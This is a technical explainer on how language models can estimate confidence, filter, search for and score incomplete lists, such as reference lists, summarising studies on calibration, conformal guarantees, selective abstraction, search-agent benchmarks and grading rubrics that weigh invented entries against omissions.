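3. Keep the candidates whose confidence is above a threshold. The more an error costs compared with an omission, the higher the threshold should be.
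4. Count the places that are still empty and report them as a shortfall.

If the six papers score 0.95 and the four guesses score 0.1, almost any threshold separates them. Real scores overlap, so most of the difficulty is in the second step.

### Four ways to estimate confidence

A model gives every token it writes a probability, and the product of these is the probability of the whole entry. Long entries score low whether or not they are true. A title of 20 tokens at 0.9 each scores only 0.12, so programs usually take an average per token instead. Averaging leaves two problems for lists. The score is for one particular wording, so a paper that the model might cite in several ways scores too low. The score is also conditional on the text before the entry. Once the answer has reached "7.", some paper has to follow, so a bland title by an author called Smith can be a likely continuation even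 if such a paper is unlikely to exist.

A program can instead show the model an entry and ask whether it is true, then use the probability of the answer "True" as the confidence. It can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. If the program asks in the same conversation, the model's input includes the ten entries it just wrote. People who have just listed ten papers mostly stand by all ten, so a model trained on their writing will probably confirm entries too often.

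With repeated sampling, the program sends the model the same question perhaps 20 times, with some randomness, and scores each item by the share of answers that contain it. The score is too high for a paper that the model invents repeatedly, and too low for papers the model knows when there are more of them than one reply can hold.

Each item can be checked in a new conversation that contains neither the list nor the number requested, so the model is under no pressure to reach that number. This takes ten extra requests and can't show that two entries are the same paper. If a made-up title seemed plausible enough for the model to write, the model may also accept it when checking. Xu, Qiu and colleagues asked 13 models to judge references, and the models did worse than chance. Asking who wrote a paper and what it found is probably a stricter check than asking whether it exists, because the model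 can't just answer "yes".

### Several right answers share the probability

Suppose a model knows six moth papers equally well and a program asks it 20 times to name one. Even if every answer is a real paper, each paper appears in only about a sixth of the answers, so its confidence score is about 0.17. An uncertain guess at a question with one right answer, such as the year of a paper, can easily score 0.5.

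In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with 12,000 questions, such as one asking for a person who won a certain award between two given years. They changed details like the range of years to get questions of similar difficulty with one, two, four or six right answers, with 500 of each kind in each of six subjects. They tried 15 ways of estimating confidence on models that included Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o.

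Llama 3.1 70B answered 48.0% of the one-answer questions correctly and 61.7% of the six-answer questions. Its confidence should have risen too, but it fell with all four methods in the table. The last two columns show how often a correct answer got higher confidence than a wrong one, where 50% is no better than chance.

| Method | Average confidence, one right answer | Average confidence, six right answers | Correct above wrong, one-answer questions | Correct above wrong, all questions mixed |
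|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, averaged | 77.6% | 71.0% | 80.9% | 73.8% |
| Repeated sampling | 51.3% | 35.9% | 80.2% | 75.3% |
| Probability of "True" | 79.2% | 75.4% | 72.9% | 66.7% |
| Stated confidence | 94.8% | 92.3% | 58.4% | 55.8% |

Repeated sampling gave confidence estimates that were only 3 points too high on one-answer questions but 26 points too low on six-answer questions. Confidence fell by 15 points in the 70B model and by 6 in the 8B model, probably because the larger model alternated between more correct answers. A threshold tuned on one-answer questions would therefore discard the largest number of known items on the subjects a model knows best.

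Asking the model whether its answer was true gave scores that depended less on how many right answers a question had. But those scores were already far too high, and they separated right answers from wrong ones less well than repeated sampling did, even on mixed questions.

Wang and colleagues' own method adds up the token probabilities of all the sampled answers, so several right answers all add to the score. It got the order right 76.7% of the time on mixed questions, slightly more often than repeated sampling. But the sum is a single score for the whole question, so when the request is for a list, it can show that the model knows something about moths and street lights but not which of the ten papers to drop.

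These questions asked for only one answer each. Sampling whole lists should reduce the problem, since a list of ten has room for all six known papers. The problem returns when the model knows more papers than the list can hold. If it knows 60 equally well and lists ten, each appears in about one list in six, the same rate as when it had to name one paper out of six. A program can avoid this by pooling the candidates from several lists and checking each one separately.

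### Papers the model has stored but can't recall

A paper that never appears among the candidates gets no score. The model may never have learned it, or may have learned it but failed to recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* separates these two cases for 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

To test whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the original passage up to the point where the fact appears, then asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. To test recall, they asked four ordinary questions without the passage, two in each direction, such as where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at that club.

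The model answered every question eight times. It passed a question if more than half of its answers were correct, not counting the few the researchers couldn't grade. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either test with the passage, and as known only if the model passed all four questions without the passage. If the model fails any of those four questions about a stored fact, that is a recall failure. If it fails both tests with the passage, it probably hasn't stored the fact, although it could fail both even if it has.

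Obscurity affected recall much more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Without reasoning first, it recalled 84.6% of the stored facts in the first group but only 63.3% in the second. Wikipedia probably gets more weight in training than most papers on moths, so the model may not have stored a larger share of those papers.

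One could measure *m*, the number of papers the model knows, by pooling the titles from several lists, asking the model eight times in fresh contexts who wrote each paper and what it studied, and looking up the answers. A paper would count as known if more than half the answers were right. The count would miss any known paper that no list mentioned.

The model might recognize some of those papers if it saw their titles. In the Wikipedia test, most models had more trouble with reversed questions when they had to produce the answer, but not when they could pick it from four options. But picking the true option is easier than rejecting an invented title when there is no real one to compare it with, so the result doesn't show that models can reliably check their own lists.

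Strict grading can also make *m* look too small. In *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*, El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025) restricted models to a fixed set of names, so a model could not lose credit for writing "PSG" instead of "Paris Saint-Germain". Llama 3.1 70B's F1 rose from 32.3% to 46.0% on questions with one or more answers. Some of that gain may not be hidden knowledge, because the set contained only names of the right kind for each question, which rules out many mistakes and makes guessing easier.

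A model should not report a shortfall after a single quick attempt. When reasoning models worked through a question before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that they couldn't recall directly, but only 5% to 20% of the facts they had not stored. For the moth papers, trying again with narrower cues, such as a decade or a type of lamp, may also help.

None of these studies measured how many attempts at a list are worthwhile. Each attempt also produces new guesses. If 5% of false candidates pass the threshold, 100 of them add about five false papers. It seems reasonable to stop when a new attempt produces no new candidate above the threshold.

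### Filtering with a statistical guarantee

A developer who picks a threshold by eye doesn't know how many errors will get through. Conformal methods set the threshold using the errors found in answers people have already checked. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) uses this approach to remove unreliable claims from a model's answer until the answer meets a target error rate.

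Suppose at least 90% of filtered lists must contain no false papers. A librarian first checks 100 lists of ten papers on other subjects, where each paper has a confidence score. For each list, the program finds the lowest threshold above which every remaining paper is real. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) restates the rule this way. If the highest-scoring false paper on a list scores 0.62, that list's threshold is just above 0.62.

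The program then sorts the 100 thresholds from lowest to highest and takes the 91st, because 0.9 × 101 is 90.9, which rounds up to 91. If that threshold is 0.8, the moth list keeps its six papers at 0.95 and loses the four guesses at 0.1. The student gets six papers and a notice that four are missing.

The guarantee is an average over many requests like those the librarian checked, so it does not mean that this list has a 90% chance of being free of errors. It also doesn't cover how many real papers are kept, since an empty list has no false papers in it. If ten of the librarian's 100 lists had an invented paper with a confidence of 0.96, the threshold would rise above 0.95 and the student would get nothing. The guarantee still holds when confidence scores are poor, but the lists can become too short to be useful.

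The new requests also have to resemble the ones used to set the threshold. A threshold set on lists of climate change papers may be too low for papers on moths, and one set on lists of ten may be too low for lists of 30, which have more chances to include a false paper. Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, note that most such methods assume a fixed distribution of questions and need the correct answers. Their own method adjusts the threshold as users click thumbs up or thumbs down. It limits the share of wrong answers among those the model gives, and gets closer to the target share as feedback accumulates. But the clicks have to be accurate, and a student who rates a list before looking up the papers may well approve the invented ones.

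### Making a doubtful detail vaguer

Deleting an entry because its year is doubtful also discards the author and title, which may be right. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) proposes selective abstraction, which replaces a doubtful detail with a vaguer statement that is more likely to be true.

The model splits its answer into single claims and rates its confidence in each. For each claim below a threshold, it writes increasingly general versions and rates those too. A program keeps the most specific version that passes, or drops the claim if none does. The model then turns the remaining claims back into ordinary text. For example, if a model gives the year 2016 with a confidence of 0.4, "between 2014 and 2018" might reach 0.9.

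To measure how much information an answer keeps, Goren and colleagues estimate how far each claim narrows down the possibilities:

information = 1 − log(number of entities that fit the claim) / log(number of entities of that type)

Wikidata, a public database, has entries for 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore has an information score of 0.39, and "born in England" has a score of 0.28. Replacing London with England keeps about 70% of the information, while deleting the birthplace loses all of it.

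They tested five models, including GPT-5.2, on 183 requests for biographies and 76 questions on other subjects. Each threshold gives a level of error and a level of retained information, and plotting these pairs produces a curve. A smaller area under the curve means fewer errors for the same amount of information. The table gives averages for the five models, with the areas multiplied by 100.

| Questions | Area when deleting doubtful claims | Area with selective abstraction | Average improvement per model |
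|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 47.2 | 38.5 | 20.7% |
| Other subjects | 25.8 | 22.1 | 13.2% |

GPT-5.2 improved most, by 35.6% on biographies. But simply asking a model to revise each doubtful claim worked nearly as well. The series of vaguer versions beat it by only 7.1% on biographies and 8.3% on other subjects, so most of the benefit probably comes from rewriting claims rather than deleting them. Chain-of-Verification, in which a model drafts an answer then checks it, did much worse. For the same amount of information, its error rate was 15.6 percentage points higher on biographies and 20.6 points higher on the other questions.

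Goren and colleagues also set thresholds with a procedure based on conformal methods, using 30% of the requests for calibration. In 100 repetitions for each model and set of questions, the actual error rate varied somewhat but was usually close to the target.

Stated confidence worked better than token probabilities or the probability of "True" in Goren and colleagues' comparison, but it was the worst of the three in Wang and colleagues' test. Goren and colleagues used newer reasoning models and claims from long answers, while Wang and colleagues' figures come from an older model and short answers. Neither result is a safe guide to reference lists, so a developer should compare the methods on lists that somebody has checked.

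For the student, selective abstraction works better on details within an entry than on whole entries. If the title and author are right, a vague year does little harm. But the student can't cite "a British study of moths and street lights from the 2010s", even if such a study exists. A list with six titles and four descriptions like this is still four papers short, and the descriptions belong with the unverified leads.

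### Agents that search the web

A model that can search can look up each candidate instead of relying on its own confidence, but it has to decide when to stop looking. Two benchmarks test this decision by having the model find every item that meets certain conditions, usually without being told how many there are.

*DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) has 900 questions, such as which countries have one to two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85%. An answer is fully correct only if it includes every right item and no wrong ones. In January 2026, the best system, Google's Gemini Deep Research Agent, gave fully correct answers to 66.1% of the questions. On another 10.3% it found every right item but added at least one wrong one, and on 10.0% it found no right items. On the remaining 13.7% or so, it found some of the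 right items and missed others.

Among answers that contained every right item, about 13% also included wrong ones, for both Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Gemini agent. Only 1.9% of all Haiku's answers were counted as having extra items, because the count excludes answers that miss a right item, and Haiku rarely found them all. Counting this way can make weaker models seem to add wrong items less often.

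Agents stop early for various reasons. On one question, GPT-5 Pro found a spreadsheet that seemed to hold all the data, but stopped after reporting that it couldn't open the file. The Gemini agent found the same data but went on to other sources and got part of the answer. Gupta and colleagues also describe the opposite failure, in which an agent submits many weak candidates in case some are right. This can raise recall but usually lowers precision.

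Scores have since risen, and by June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 0.931, according to LLM Stats (2026), presumably on F1, the benchmark's main measure. OpenRouter's *DeepSearchQA* (2026) shows that results depend heavily on how much an agent may search. With the same search engine, Claude Opus 5 gave complete and correct lists for 34.8% of questions when it had one turn to search, 58.0% with five turns and 77.0% with 25. It could read only excerpts from the results, so these figures are lower than they would be for an agent that opens whole pages.

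In one of OpenRouter's example runs, an agent had to find the universities that appeared in three different rankings. It named two of the five and gave its confidence as 55%, but it had never searched separately for one of the rankings. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, an October 2026 paper, has a category for this called "premature stopping", which its evaluation prompt applies to agents that stop before they have gathered every item. A reader could tell from the 55% that something might be wrong, but the agent could have shown them where to look by adding, "I did not check the US ranking."

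*WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets larger tasks, such as making a table of all 533 Taylor Swift concerts from 2010 to May 2025. The best system tested got 5.1% of the tables entirely right. Recall was well below precision, so omissions were the larger problem. After a failed search, agents often gave up instead of trying other search terms. They then answered with what they had or filled the gaps from memory, and sometimes made things up.

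In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol reached an F1 of 84.0% on individual cells, but only 21 of its 100 tables were complete and correct, according to OpenRouter's *WideSearch* (2026). In another run, which allowed one turn of searching, an agent found three of the six clinics near an address in Fresno. It wrote "Not available" for one clinic's Saturday hours, which it didn't have. A missing row has no cell for a note like this, so an incomplete table needs a note outside it about the missing items.

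Repeating the whole task helps, but only if there is a way to pick out the good answers. Wong and colleagues ran Kimi K2 up to 128 times on each task and used the answer key to select its best attempt. F1 for the cells rose to nearly 80%, but fewer than 20% of the tables were perfect in even one attempt. A user doesn't have the answer key. They could merge the attempts instead, but the merged table would include the wrong rows from every attempt, so an agent would still have to check each row against a source.

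## Scoring an incomplete but honest list

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is one reason models keep guessing. If "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer, a guess can only raise the expected score, however unlikely it is to be right. Developers use these scores to choose between training methods and model versions, so they tend to end up with models that guess.

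The researchers looked at ten influential tests, including IFEval, and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an answer that admits ignorance may still score below a fair answer with factual errors.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a revised version of the argument in Nature as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). They ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

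| Model and instructions | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, scoring not mentioned | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to make its best guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to make its best guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini looked better than GPT-5-mini, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When both had to guess, GPT-5-mini scored higher. Guessing gave it about 6 more correct answers and 56 more wrong ones per hundred questions, so roughly one in ten of the extra answers was right. The four guesses on the moth list have the same odds.

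Kalai and colleagues trace the guesses themselves to the first stage of training. They prove, for a simplified setting, that if a model is trained only to predict text, its error rate on arbitrary facts will be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear just once in its training data. If a fifth of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The researchers point out that references don't fit this account so well. Most papers appear many times, on authors' websites and in other papers' bibliographies, yet models often invent references. One explanation they offer is that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

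### Stating the penalty in the question

They propose stating the scoring rule in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is how confident the model should be before it answers. The penalty is 1 point when *t* is 0.5, 3 points when it is 0.75, and 9 points when it is 0.9. (The 2025 version prints 2 for 0.75, but the formula gives 3.) A model given this rule can guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and hold back when the penalty is high.

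The researchers tried this on SimpleQA with four larger models. They also tested a safeguard in which a model answers twice and withholds its answer if the two answers differ. The safeguard lowered every model's accuracy because it withheld some correct answers, and GPT-5's fell from 0.49 to 0.42. When the scoring included a penalty of 1 per error, the safeguard raised every model's score.

| Model | Penalty of 1, not stated | Penalty of 1, stated | Stated, with the safeguard |
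|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Without the safeguard, stating the penalty still helped all four models, but at the higher penalties of 3 and 9 they all scored below zero and would have done better by answering nothing. A model can follow the rule and still fail because it overestimates how likely its answers are to be correct.

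Kalai and colleagues also report that the safeguard helps when errors carry no penalty and the model is told so in the question. That result is weaker than it looks, because they changed the safeguard in this condition so that the model picked the better of its two answers instead of withholding one.

The researchers acknowledge that people rarely tell a chatbot how much an error would matter to them. A test that states the penalty for errors measures whether a model can adjust to it, but a test without a stated penalty is closer to what most users get, so a thorough grader would run both.

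### From one answer to a list

This work treats each response as a single unit. For open-ended requests, the 2025 paper suggests counting any response that contains a falsehood as an error, though it adds that degrees of error would be more natural. Lists need those degrees, because otherwise a list with one invented paper out of ten gets the same score as a list with ten.

Suppose a grader has a reference set of ten moth papers and receives three answers to the student's request. The short list has six correct papers and a note that the model can't confidently recall any more. The padded list has the same six papers and four invented ones. The refusal has no papers.

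| Score | Short list | Padded list | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match with the reference set | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Has ten entries | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.6 | undefined |
| Recall | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| F1 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0 |
| +1 per correct entry, −1 per wrong entry | 6 | 2 | 0 |

Exact match is accuracy applied to a list. It gives all three answers 0, but it still encourages padding, because a list of six can never match a set of ten, while a list padded with four guesses can if every entry is right. This is the earlier argument about guessing, but with much longer odds. If the first six entries each have a confidence of 0.95, the guesses each have 0.1, and the entries are independent, the chance of a match is 0.95⁶ × 0.1⁴, or about one in 14,000.

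Counting entries ranks the padded list first, a flaw it shares with ErrorBench's count-based score. Recall doesn't distinguish the short list from the padded one. Precision does, but it would also give a perfect score to a list of one safe paper. Only F1 and the net score in the last row rank the three answers sensibly, though adding another guess can raise one score and lower the other.

### When one more guess pays

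Let each correct entry earn 1 point and each wrong entry cost λ points. An entry with confidence *p* changes the expected score by *p* − λ(1 − *p*), which is positive when

*p* > λ/(1 + λ)

This is the threshold for single answers, applied to each entry. Because the total is a sum, the decision about one paper doesn't depend on the others. When λ is 1, the threshold is 0.5, which again keeps the six papers and drops the four guesses. When λ is 19, the threshold is 0.95, and at any higher λ an empty list is the best answer. The earlier rule for partial abstention, with a penalty of 1 for an error and 0.3 for an omission, corresponds to a λ of about 2.3.

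The padded list scores 6 − 4λ, which is 2 when λ is 1, 0 when λ is 1.5, and −6 when λ is 3. So by choosing λ, the grader decides whether six real papers mixed with four false ones are better than no papers.

For F1, suppose a list of *L* entries contains *T* correct ones on average, and the reference set has *N* items. The expected F1 is 2*T*/(*L* + *N*). Another entry with confidence *p* changes it to 2(*T* + *p*)/(*L* + *N* + 1), which is higher when

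*p* > *T*/(*L* + *N*)

The right-hand side is half the current F1. Six papers at 0.95 confidence each give 5.7 correct entries on average, for an F1 of 2 × 5.7/16, or 0.7125. Adding a guess therefore raises the expected F1 if its confidence is above about 0.356. A guess at 0.36 is probably wrong, but the model should still add it if F1 is all that matters.

The four guesses at 0.1 are still not worth adding, because they would lower the expected F1 to 0.61. Four guesses at 0.4 would raise it to 0.73, even though more than half of them would be false on average. With λ at 1, the four guesses at 0.4 would lower the net score from 5.4 to 4.6.

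Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved the general rule in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*. If confidence is calibrated, the best threshold is half the highest F1 that the program can reach. F1 can't exceed 1, so the threshold can't exceed 0.5, and a program scored on F1 never gains by requiring more than 50% confidence before it lists an item.

The threshold also falls as the model knows less. With only two papers, each with a 0.95 probability of being correct, the F1 is 0.32, and adding a guess raises the expected score if its probability of being correct is above 0.16. F1 therefore encourages the most guessing on the subjects a model knows least about. At the extreme, Lipton and colleagues show that a program with no information does best by listing everything. In their medical indexing example, programs label articles with some of 26,853 subject terms. A program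 that has lost the information needed to recognise a rare term can maximise the average F1 per term by applying that term very often.

F0.5, a weighted version of F1, reduces the problem by counting precision more heavily than recall. By the same algebra, its threshold is four-fifths of the score instead of half. For the six moth papers, the score is 0.84, so a guess needs a confidence of 0.67.

### What exact match hides

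An exam in traditional Chinese medicine shows how much these choices matter. *TCMQA* (Huang, Lin and Lin, 2026) tested 29 small and mid-sized open models on 38,279 questions from licensing exams. Each question has five options, and 2,386 questions have more than one correct option, 3.5 on average. The main score is exact match, but the paper also reports precision, recall and the number of options each model named.

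| Model | Exact match | Precision | Recall | F1 | Options named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 55.0% | 92.4% | 90.4% | 90.1% | 3.40 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.1% | 76.3% | 83.4% | 77.8% | 3.82 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 4.9% | 81.3% | 42.2% | 51.4% | 1.84 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.0% | 69.0% | 20.2% | 30.7% | 0.90 |

The two smallest models in the table both score very poorly on exact match. Most of the options Qwen3.5-2B named were correct, and its main error was naming too few. Gemma 3 270M named less than one option per question. Since 70% of the options are correct, picking at random would have given the same precision, so its answers show no sign of knowledge.

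F1 can also reward a model for selecting everything here. A model that ticked all five options every time would have an F1 of about 0.8, slightly higher than Gemma 3 12B. Graders who use F1 should calculate the score for this list-everything strategy, described by Lipton and colleagues, before praising a model. The strategy is easy to carry out only when the request supplies the options, because nobody can list every possible moth paper.

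### When nobody knows how many items there should be

For a biography or a broad research topic, no one can write out a complete reference set. Graders often use a measure called F1@*K* instead. *VERISCORE* (2024), which took it from an earlier method called SAFE, splits a response into claims and checks each one against search results. If *S* of *T* claims have support, then:

- precision = *S*/*T*
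- recall = *S*/*K*, or 1 if *S* is greater than *K*
- F1@*K* = the F1 of these two figures, or 0 if no claim has support

*K* is the number of supported claims that earns full recall. It is separate from *k*, the number the user asked for, although a grader could make them equal. *VERISCORE* sets *K* to the median number of claims in all the tested models' responses on a subject. As a result, adding long-winded models to the comparison can lower the other models' scores.

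With *K* at 10, the short moth list scores 0.75 and the padded one scores 0.6, the same as with ordinary F1. With *K* at 6, they score 1 and 0.75. With *K* at 20, they score 0.46 and 0.40.

The measure fails when *K* is greater than the number of true items. If *K* is 25, a complete and correct list of the five Olympic ring colours scores only 0.33. When *S* is below *K*, the formula simplifies to 2*S*/(*T* + *K*), so the half-of-F1 rule applies and another entry raises the expected score if the checker has more than a 17% chance of accepting it. There is no sixth ring colour, but a checker might accept "white", the background of the Olympic flag. If *K* were 5, adding white could not raise the score.

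Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, found that common measures, including *VERISCORE*, give credit for any claim with evidence, even if it has nothing to do with the request. Removing the irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points for every training method they tested that produced long answers. Changing *K*, the evidence source or the judge affected the results more than any of the five training methods did.

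*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) rejects *K* as a "semi-arbitrary constant" and reports the number of supported claims next to precision. For a list, this is often the clearest choice, because "six entries, all correct" is more informative than 0.75. But the two numbers don't rank the models when one gives more correct entries and another makes fewer mistakes.

If a document contains all the items, the grader can set *K* to *n*. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) covers such a case, in which the response must include every claim on a supplied list.

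### Missing references, repeats and unverifiable entries

An incomplete reference set distorts scores more when errors carry a penalty. If the model lists a seventh moth paper that exists but isn't in the set, it loses the point it should have earned and also receives the penalty, so its score is 1 + λ too low. When λ is 9, one missing paper lowers the score by ten points. The reference set therefore needs to be more complete when the penalty is strict than when it is lenient.

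*Beyond Precision* (2026) builds its reference set from documents that a search retrieves for each question. This allows graders to estimate recall on open subjects, but the set leaves out whatever the search missed. It is safer to use the set only for recall and to measure precision by looking up each entry separately, as the citation checkers do. If a paper outside the set is real and on the subject, the grader can add it and rescore all the answers.

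Some entries will remain unresolved. Giving them 0 points is reasonable because a model then gains nothing from naming papers no one can trace. The grader should also report the number of unresolved entries, since a list of ten untraceable papers would otherwise look the same as a refusal.

The scoring needs a rule for repeats because a checker that looks at entries one at a time will approve each copy. A list of six real papers and four repeats would then get perfect precision and a recall of 10/10. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* avoids this by counting only unique claims towards recall. For papers, the grader also has to count a preprint and its later journal version as one item. A repeat doesn't need a large penalty, because readers can usually see it.

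### Crediting a notice, and checking it

None of the scores so far distinguish a short list with a notice from one without. Deducting a point from a short list without a notice fixes this. Adding a point for a notice instead can reward a model for stopping too soon. Suppose λ is 3 and the model could add a tenth paper with a confidence of 0.95. That paper is worth 0.95 − 3 × 0.05, or 0.8 points on average. If a notice earns 1 point, the model scores higher on average by leaving out the paper and including a notice. The deduction avoids this because a complete list needs no notice and so loses no points.

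The notice also has to be true. The grader can check "only six exist" against the reference set, and should penalize a false claim of this kind as heavily as an invented paper. To check "I found six in this search", the grader needs the search log. A claim about what the model can recall is the hardest to check.

### Lists that stop too soon

A model can also keep its precision high by leaving out items it could have given. Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, measured such omissions using Formula 1 races. Models had to explain a team's decisions from supplied timing data, and a program worked out every checkable fact that a good explanation should include, so recall could be calculated exactly.

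In English, Grok 4.3 had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.84. In Portuguese, its precision was 0.89, but its recall was only 0.46. It made about half as many claims as in English. A grader who looked only at precision would have seen a small improvement.

Santillana emphasises that Grok, the most precise model in Portuguese, came last on F1. That ranking is fragile because Grok's lead in precision over GPT-5.5 was 0.001, and four of the six models had an F1 between 0.61 and 0.63. The fall in Grok's own recall is better evidence for measuring both precision and recall. Some of the omissions may have been sensible, because the main prompt asked for an explanation, not every fact. But when a second prompt asked for every fact, the average recall of five models fell from 0.60 to 0.47.

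In that test, the models were given all the facts. When a list comes from memory, a recall of 0.6 could mean that the model knows only six papers or that it left out some that it knows. To tell these apart, the grader can divide the number of correct entries by an estimate of *m*, the number of papers the model knows. Six correct entries would be everything the model knows if *m* is six, but only two-thirds if *m* is nine. The grader should keep this figure separate from the main score because *m* is only an estimate.

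### A verdict for each part

*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) scored partial answers in more detail. Each question had three parts, and the reference material covered one, two or all of them. For example, a student might ask an admissions assistant whether an overseas degree qualifies, what English score is required and whether a 70% average is enough, but the material might answer only the first two.

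Each of the five such questions, on subjects including British immigration and software tools, had six versions of the material. Three versions covered a single part, two covered two parts and one covered everything. The resulting 30 cases had 50 covered parts and 40 uncovered ones. The partial versions were meant to make an unsupported conclusion tempting. For example, one included the fact that a visa applicant had paid a health surcharge, but not what the payment bought, so a model might wrongly infer that healthcare would be free.

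A judge model gave each part one of six verdicts, and most of them have a close equivalent on a list of papers.

| Verdict | What the answer does | On a list of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Answers a covered part from the material alone | A correct entry |
| Answer plus claim | Answers a covered part but adds something unsupported | A real paper with a made-up co-author |
| Correct withholding | Makes no claim about an uncovered part | An empty place instead of a guess |
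| Unsupported claim | Makes a claim about an uncovered part | An invented paper |
| Unnecessary withholding | Leaves a covered part unanswered | A known paper left out |
| Refusal | Declines on safety or policy grounds | The same |

A claim was scored the same with or without a hedge, so "I don't know, but it usually depends on your income" counted as unsupported. Leaving a gap without mentioning it counted as correct withholding. That is too generous for a list of ten, because the reader needs to know why four entries are missing.

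Mohammadi tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, with five answers per case. The default prompt included the material but no instructions for using it. Another version added a one-sentence instruction to answer only from the material and to say so if it didn't cover part of the question.

| Measure | Claude Haiku 4.5: default | With the sentence | Llama 3.1 8B: default | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
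| Uncovered parts with an unsupported claim | 71% | 0% | 90% | 6% |
| Covered parts with an added claim | 25% | 2% | 26% | 8% |
| Covered parts left unanswered | 0% | 0% | 1% | 7% |

The sentence almost eliminated the gap-filling but slightly increased the Llama model's omissions. Telling models that a shorter list was acceptable worked less reliably in Barali and Paudel's study, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. Here the instruction also gave the models something to write in place of each missing answer, and no schema set a minimum number of answers.

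Most of the remaining errors were answers that overstated the material. For example, "Many job sites prohibit bots" became a flat "No", and a score that most programmes require became the score the applicant needed.

### How far to trust the judge

Those figures depend on a judge that was itself Claude Haiku 4.5. To check the judge, Mohammadi labelled three samples of 30 parts without seeing its verdicts. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

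In the first round, the human and the judge agreed on 28 of 30 parts (kappa 0.89). Both disagreements involved a correct answer with an extra claim, which the rules didn't yet cover. After "answer plus claim" became a verdict, agreement fell to 18 of 30 (kappa 0.45). Of the twelve disagreements, five were the human's mistakes, three were clear mistakes by the judge and four were borderline. Clearer rules raised agreement to 20 of 30 in the third round (kappa 0.52). A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, agreed with the human on 22 of the same 30 (kappa 0.61).

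So the person and the judges could tell whether a part had an answer, but they often disagreed about whether that answer went slightly too far. The samples are small, and the only human labeller also wrote the rules. The results still show that a good agreement figure doesn't carry over when the rules change.

Changing the judge also changed how the two models compared. The table gives the share of parts that each model either answered correctly or was right not to answer.

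| Answers | Judged by Claude Haiku 4.5 | Judged by Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, default | 54% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, default | 44% | 32% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, with the sentence | 99% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with the sentence | 87% | 81% |

The Haiku judge scored Haiku 10 points higher than Llama under the default prompt, with a 95% interval from 1 to 19. The difference disappeared when the Sonnet judge scored the same answers. Haiku was then 2 points worse, with an interval from 11 points worse to 8 points better.

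Haiku may have favoured its own answers, since switching the judge to Sonnet raised the rate of added claims found in them from 25% to 56%. But the rate for Llama's answers also rose, from 26% to 41%, so most of the change is probably because Haiku was a more lenient judge overall. Both judges come from the same company, and nobody has tried a judge from another company. The drop in gap-filling is much more reliable than the ranking, because it was large under both judges.

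RAGAS, an off-the-shelf measure, did worse. It scores the share of an answer's statements that the source supports, and it counted "I don't have that information" as unsupported. In one check, it gave less than full marks to all 20 answers, including five that the human considered clean. A grader who used it on the student's request could penalise the short list for including a notice that it is incomplete.

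### A rubric for lists

The rubric below combines these rules for a request for *k* items. No study has tested this combination, and the point values are a first suggestion for a grader who thinks a false reference does about three times as much harm as a correct one does good.

| What the grader finds | Points |
|---|---|
| Correct entry | +1 |
| Correct entry with a minor wrong detail, such as the year | +0.5 |
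| Wrong or invented entry | −3 |
| Entry marked as a guess, correct | +0.5 |
| Entry marked as a guess, wrong | −0.25 |
| Repeat, placeholder or unresolved entry | 0 |
| Fewer than *k* entries and no notice | −1 |
| False statement about the shortfall | −3 |

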